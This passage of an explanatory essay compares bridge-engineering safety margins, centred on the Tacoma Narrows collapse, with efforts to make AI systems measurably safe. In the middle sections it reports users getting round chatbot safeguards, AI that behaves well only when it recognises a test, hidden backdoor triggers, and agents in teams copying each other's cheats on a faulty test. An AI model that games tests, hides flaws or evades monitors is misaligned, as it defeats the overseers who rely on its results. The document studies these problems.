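Tacoma is also an awkward precedent for anyone who hopes theory will replace testing. In the 2024 talk, Russell says developers who build AI to be safe by construction "don't have to do any testing". He was more careful in a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. He explained that to prove air traffic control software prevents collisions, engineers must first describe how aircraft can move, including how fast they can accelerate. The proof applies to real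 aircraft only as long as they move as described.

Tacoma's designers modeled the wind as a steady sideways pressure. Their model left out any force that depended on the deck's own motion, so a correct proof based on it would not have helped.

### Where calculation runs out

In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) considers why a bridge designer would think a safety factor of 3 is enough. The designer can simulate the bridge under many plausible conditions and require the force on every piece of steel to stay below its strength divided by 3. The safety factor has to cover everything the simulations get wrong. Steelmakers can supply good figures for variation in the metal. Weather records help predict future storms, but they are a poor guide to the most extreme ones. Wind-driven oscillations are harder still to predict, because the deck's behaviour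 can shift from regular to chaotic, which neither calculation nor simulation handles well.

Holtman answers that the designer relies on a safety culture, the written and unwritten rules a profession uses to decide what science alone cannot settle. These rules reflect values as well as evidence. For example, car engineers accept more deaths per kilometre travelled than aircraft engineers do. Holtman expects industries that adopt AGI to extend their existing safety cultures, but thinks a system that learns from people will produce feedback even harder to predict than a bridge's.

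People's behavior can cause problems for bridges too. In 2000, sixty years after the Tacoma collapse, London's Millennium footbridge had to close almost as soon as it opened. Green and Unruh attribute this to feedback between the bridge and the people walking across it.

Holtman also imagines two accidents at a car factory run by an AGI. In the first, the AGI considers driving a robot into the building that houses its own computer. It has learned that this brings a penalty, but it has painted the robot with pink polka dots, a pattern it never saw in training, and it wrongly predicts that the penalty will almost certainly not apply. In the second, it speeds up production in a way that makes the factory explode 20 minutes later. Engineers could estimate the risk of the first accident by simulation because they know what to simulate. The second is closer to the Tacoma collapse because the danger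 lies in a process that nobody has thought to include in the simulation.

A safety culture is limited by what its members understand. Suspension bridge designers in the 1930s had respected experts and shared methods, yet they had stopped checking for wind-driven movement. Holtman explains how engineers come to agree on a safety factor, but that explanation doesn't show that the factor is right.

### Would a detailed specification work?

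Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, called AI safety researchers' dismissal of other engineers' methods "one of the dumbest mistakes" that such clever people have ever made. Byrnes wrote his post partly as a reply. In 2022 Achiam proposed hundreds of pages of documentation that would set out specific behaviours and acceptable error rates for each area in which people use AI.

Byrnes's main answer is the example of an AGI that runs a company, because nobody can list all the tasks it would have to do. He thinks that listing only what the system must not do, such as breaking the law, would fail too. A system that obeys only the letter of the rules will find loopholes however long the list is, while one that obeys their spirit doesn't need a long list, because "Don't do bad things" would work just as well.

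The second half of that reply overlooks that people who mean well still disagree about what is bad, and that developers can use a detailed specification to tell a well-meaning system which answer they want. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, defends detailed rules in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He wants AI systems to follow a specification exactly where it is clear and, where it is not, to do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. One commenter on Byrnes's post points out that AI companies already write a giant specification of how a chatbot should behave, and that it grows as their models become more capable.

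Barak also denies that engineers must fully understand a system before relying on it. People already use contracts, regulations and technical specifications to control corporations and large programs. For high-stakes uses, he wants compliance to any required number of "nines", where 99.9% is three nines and 99.99% is four. He says nobody knows how to achieve this yet. Commercial aviation has reached about seven nines, with one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but it took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled roughly a hundredfold. Barak thinks AI developers have much less time and face far more that can go wrong.

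Specialists in system safety partly support Achiam. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is so novel that engineers must reinvent safety. But they would not consider a specification enough, because accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. In their reading of past disasters, people usually knew about the hazard but their organisations failed to act on it.

Another of Byrnes's commenters recommends the methods of Nancy Leveson, an expert on industrial accidents. Engineers using them start from the outcomes they want to avoid and work back to the states in which those outcomes become possible. If lightning must not strike a device, for example, the design has already failed when the device is outdoors in a thunderstorm. This approach might have helped at Tacoma. Everyone could see the deck move in the wind, and an authority that treated large movements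 as a hazard in themselves could have closed the bridge without knowing anything about flutter. The actual authority tried to reduce the movement but kept the bridge open to traffic in the meantime.

### Learning by trial and error

Bridge engineers learned a great deal from bridges that fell, including the Dee bridge and Tacoma Narrows. AI developers might likewise release systems without waiting for a theory, watch how they fail and correct them.

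Byrnes replies that this works only if people survive the failures. He expects AGIs eventually to outnumber and outperform humans, and to have chances to make their power permanent. Their decisions have to be good the first time they get such a chance. His former colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem with their solar instrument. They could test it against heat and radiation but could not try it in the sun's atmosphere before the launch, and it worked the first time.

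Physicists at Los Alamos had the same problem on a larger scale before they exploded the first atomic bomb. They wondered whether the heat would start a self-sustaining fusion reaction among nitrogen nuclei in the air. According to a talk reprinted in (Roughly) Daily (2023), they did the analysis and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Nobody had ever seen such a failure, so the margin came entirely from theory. They could trust it because physicists understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well.

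If AI improves gradually, developers could test each system before building a slightly stronger one. Byrnes compares this to checking whether a bomb will ignite the atmosphere by first setting off one with a tenth of its yield, then one with two tenths. Each safe explosion shows only that the threshold, if there is one, is above that yield.

But flutter has a threshold too, and engineers can approach it safely in a wind tunnel because the damping they measure falls towards zero as the wind speed nears that threshold. Gradual testing gives a warning if the testers know what to measure, and engineers know from theory to measure damping. AI developers would need to find something that changes as reliably before a serious failure.

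Others doubt that AI engineers will get only one attempt. Barak expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, so that lessons carry over, and he thinks humanity can survive even an unaligned superintelligence. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience as the main protection against catastrophe and warns that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. How useful bridges are as a precedent depends heavily on who is right, because engineers can build a better bridge after even the worst collapse.

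### Reliable parts in new conditions

Some of Byrnes's commenters would start with a more modest goal than AGI. One suggests making a single response from a language model 99.99% reliable at a narrow task. The commenter argues that car engineers' work is worth doing even though it doesn't solve every problem that cars cause.

Byrnes answers that this is like engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at less than 10 kilometres an hour. The car may be 99.99% reliable there but 10% reliable or worse at high speed in cold rain. His objection concerns distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which people use it. Engineers can apply results from one set of conditions to another only if they understand the system well enough to know what will change. Byrnes accepts that language models can be very reliable in familiar situations,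 but notes that users can trick every model built so far into breaking its rules.

Small error rates also add up when a system works for a long time without supervision. A system that gets each step right 99.99% of the time has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, but only a 37% chance of completing 10,000.

A commenter with a background in large computer systems proposes redundancy instead. If 99.9% of the AI systems in a data centre behave well, they could check one another, much as engineers build reliable networks from unreliable machines. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if two components each fail once in 1,000 uses, and fail independently, they fail together once in a million uses. But independence is hard to achieve with AI systems, especially copies of the same network. If even a tenth of each component's failures come from a cause that affects both, they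 fail together about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often.

### Wind does not look for weaknesses

Wind brought down the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, but AI systems have to cope with people who deliberately try to make them fail. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one request in ten million, testers who try a million random requests have a 90% chance of seeing no failure. An attacker, however, can keep rewording a request until one version works, then pass it on to others. The reliability index in bridge codes assumes that loads vary independently of the structure's strength, but an attacker chooses requests that exploit the chatbot's weaknesses.

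Tests may also miss flaws that an AI system or a person has hidden. A wind-tunnel model can mislead engineers because it is small, but it cannot hide anything from them. Dalrymple and colleagues worry about AI that recognises features found only in test environments and behaves well just long enough to pass. They also cite work showing that someone could hide a flaw in a network so well that finding it without the trigger would be as hard as breaking a code.

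Barak would put more effort into detecting attackers than into refusing their requests, because an attacker can try again after a refusal but must avoid detection on every attempt. If a monitor has a 1% chance of catching each attempt, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one in 300. This again assumes that the attempts are independent, and a careful attacker will look for the kind of request that the monitor always misses. Barak himself compares the problem to computer security, where engineers do not expect any one defence to hold and use several that overlap.

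## Attempts to give AI systems measurable safety margins

### Safety reserves as worst-case error

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), IBM researcher Kush Varshney expressed the safety factor and the safety margin in the mathematics of machine learning. Developers normally train a model to keep its average error low. Varshney argues that a low average is not enough for a system that will diagnose only a handful of patients, or that may meet conditions missing from its training data. He proposes that developers examine the conditions in which the model performs worst relative to the best possible model.

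Write θ for the conditions that the developers are unsure about, R(h, θ) for the error of a model h in those conditions, and R*(θ) for the lowest error that any model could achieve there. Developers can then choose the model that limits either of these:

max over θ of R(h, θ)/R*(θ)

max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

If a model is wrong 5% of the time and the best possible model is wrong 2% of the time, the ratio of their error rates is 2.5 and the difference is 3 percentage points. The ideal ratio is 1, so a ratio of 2.5 means the model makes two and a half times as many errors as necessary, whereas a safety factor of 2.5 would reassure a bridge engineer.

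The two measures can favour different models:

| | Best possible | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in ordinary conditions | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Error in difficult conditions | 20% | 24% | 28% |
| Worst ratio | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Worst difference | 0 | 4 points | 8 points |

Developers who limit the ratio would choose model B, and those who limit the difference would choose model A. Even the best possible model is wrong a fifth of the time in difficult conditions, so a perfect score on either measure does not make a system safe. Developers also rarely know the best achievable error, and they can search for the worst case only among conditions they have thought of. Tacoma's designers, for example, could have listed every steady wind up to 120 mph and still left out flutter.

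Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, propose a safety margin that is easier to check because developers can measure the two risks it compares. They would cap the risk of harm to a protected group, such as a racial minority, at 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. If a model's error rate is 4% for other people, it could be at most 5% for the protected group.

### Certified robustness

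Image classifiers can change their answer after alterations too small for a person to notice. A robustness certificate guarantees that no alteration below a stated size will change the answer for a particular image. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave it a rigorous mathematical basis.

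The method makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. That answer cannot change as long as the alteration is smaller than

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 0.5, p₁ at 90% and p₂ at 10%, the radius R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64.

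An alteration shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, in the worst case straight towards the boundary where the classifier's answer changes. If 90% of the copies are on the correct side, that boundary is at least 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, or 0.64 when the standard deviation is 0.5. Any smaller shift leaves more than half of the copies on the correct side.

The radius is measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, on a scale where 1 is the full range from black to white. A radius of 0.64 allows an attacker to change one value by 163 of its 255 steps, or a thousand values by about 5 steps each. If the change is spread evenly over every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, each value changes by less than half a step.

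The certified radius is a margin in the engineer's sense. If attackers can make alterations of up to 0.4, an image with a radius of 0.64 has a safety factor of 1.6. But larger radii require more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3. The classifier used for the 0.5 radius was 67% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 44% for the one used for the radius of 3.

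The certificates also take a lot of computing, because researchers must estimate the probabilities from repeated runs. *RRISE* (2026) reports that the 2019 method takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor for 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Much recent work tries to reduce this time, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up. Other researchers have raised accuracy. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) use a second network to clean the noisy copies before classifying them, and train the classifier to tolerate that network's mistakes. They report record certified accuracy on three standard datasets, including ImageNet.

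The results remain modest. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports tests in which ordinary smoothing needed 2,000 runs per image and certified correct answers for 56% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of only 0.14. The paper's own method needs 51 runs but gives up the guarantee for each image. It guarantees instead that, on average, attackers will change the answer and still get the certifier's approval for at most 5% of images. This holds only if the submitted images, before any tampering, resemble the sample the researchers used to set up the method.

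A certificate of this kind guarantees that similar inputs get the same answer, but that answer may be wrong. It is even less informative about a chatbot, because someone can replace every word of a dangerous request and keep its meaning, or add the word "not" and reverse it. No fixed distance therefore separates harmless changes from harmful ones. Researchers mostly have test results for agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions. *AgentPerturb* (2026) measures how well ten models cope when researchers disturb an agent's task without changing its goal. Such tests can expose weaknesses, but they don't establish how large a disturbance an agent can safely handle.

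### Proofs about program code

Ordinary software can have much stronger guarantees than a neural network. Programmers often look for crashes by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude turned such tests into mathematical proofs for 123 open-source libraries.

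EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs built from the libraries will finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs assume that each program does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory and runs on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. The project took a few weeks.

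This guarantee is the closest software comes to a load rating, because it states a limit, a kind of failure and the conditions of use. The proof covers every input below 64 megabytes. Fuzzing could never try them all, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. If an operator expects files of up to 16 megabytes, the safety factor is 4. The proof does not cover inputs above the 64-megabyte limit, on which the program might crash at once or keep working indefinitely.

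A separate program called Rocq checks every proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs an ideal job for language models because the checker rejects any nonsense they produce and they have to try again.

A program can be wrong without crashing. A compression library, for example, might finish normally but return a damaged file every time. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with such errors, in which software breaks the unstated rules for how it should work. These errors rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, and proving that a program never crashes does not rule them out.

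The mathematical model may also differ from the real machine. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof about xv6, a small operating system kernel, that takes 1.6 million lines to cover 6,657 lines of code. The work uncovered 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the processor model that the proof relied on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fuzzes a verified compression program and finds a memory error in the runtime, the supporting software underneath it.

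Engineers can reduce this risk by extending proofs to more of the system. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete program compiled for x86 processors, which most servers and many personal computers use. The proof covers the machine code itself, so it holds even if the compiler that produced that code from source code has bugs.

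All these proofs are about program code, not the behaviour of a neural network. A chatbot could run on software that provably never crashes and still explain how to make a nerve agent.

### A ceiling on an agent's failures

Engineers can get around this difficulty by restricting what the network can do instead of explaining how it works. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) proposes a filter between an agent and its tools. Engineers describe the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, which might include whether a database has a backup. Records of earlier runs show how these facts change after each action. The method uses these records to calculate an upper limit on the probability that the agent will cause an unsafe outcome, such as deleting the database, before its task ends. The limit applies to any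 language model that obeys the filter.

The method measures risk as a probability per task, so the total risk grows with use. It also leaves out anything the chosen facts do not describe. If those facts include whether a payment has gone out but not who received it, the agent can pay the wrong person and still stay below its risk ceiling.

### From one agent to many

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, where a test of a single agent can be badly misleading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly.

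In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of their submissions. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

If agents cheated independently at the solo rate of 7%, there would be a 69% chance that at least one agent in a team of 16 cheated. One accepted cheat can then lead most of the team to cheat. Rejecting cheats had a limited effect. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw them in the record still cheated.

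Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried an "accepted" label. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Part of that gap may exist because some problems are easier to cheat on, which would make both an agent and its neighbours more likely to cheat. Stronger evidence of copying comes from experiments in which Vaid chose what the shared record showed. In one, adding a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96%.

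The agents' cheating resembles flutter in that it can sustain itself, though Vaid does not compare them with a bridge. On the first problem in the networks, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. A counterpart to damping would be the average number of further cheats each cheat causes. Cheating would die out if that number were below one and spread if it were above one. Conditions also matter, as wind speed does for a bridge, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

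Most experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and the results do not apply equally to every model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Even so, the rate at which a model cheated alone was not an upper limit on how often it cheated in a team. Here, other agents caused the distribution shift that Byrnes worries about.

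### Buffers in company safety policies

AI companies use another kind of margin in their safety policies. They test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and try to set the warning threshold below the dangerous level. The gap should give them time to add safeguards before a model reaches that level.

The early policies spaced these tests by effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required a test after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for a test after every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for one after every sixfold increase. If effective compute quadrupled every year, the compute intervals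 alone would mean a test every 6 months at OpenAI, every 12 months at Anthropic and about every 15 months at Google DeepMind.

But effective compute measures what goes into a model, and a dangerous ability could appear at any point between one test and the next. To choose a safe interval between tests, a company would have to know how fast the ability grows with compute.

Later versions rely more on judgement. Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the fourfold increase as one trigger for a full assessment but lengthened the time limit to six months. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sets alert thresholds to warn that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. Of the three policies, it describes a buffer most clearly, but it gives no general figure for the buffer's size. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires tests of new frontier models before release and defines "High"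 and "Critical" levels of ability, each with its own safeguards.

An alarm also has to lead to action. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. Its policy still has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies if the company observes or expects the speed-up. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. The alarm went off early, as it should with a buffer, but Anthropic both wrote the threshold and decided when it had met it.

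### Who sets the margin

Bridge designers take their load factors from a published code, and public authorities review their work. Outside review can fail, as it did at Tacoma, where the federal agencies involved trusted the consultants' reputation. But it prevents the designer's employer from lowering the required margin when a project runs late.

AI has no equivalent of a bridge design code. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, notes that most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary and that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. It takes defence in depth from safety engineering, meaning the use of several safeguards in case one fails. It sets no numerical margin and warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use.

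In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 to carry out a voluntary accord they signed in September, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These standards could require companies to test their models and report the results, without specifying how large a safety margin any model must have.
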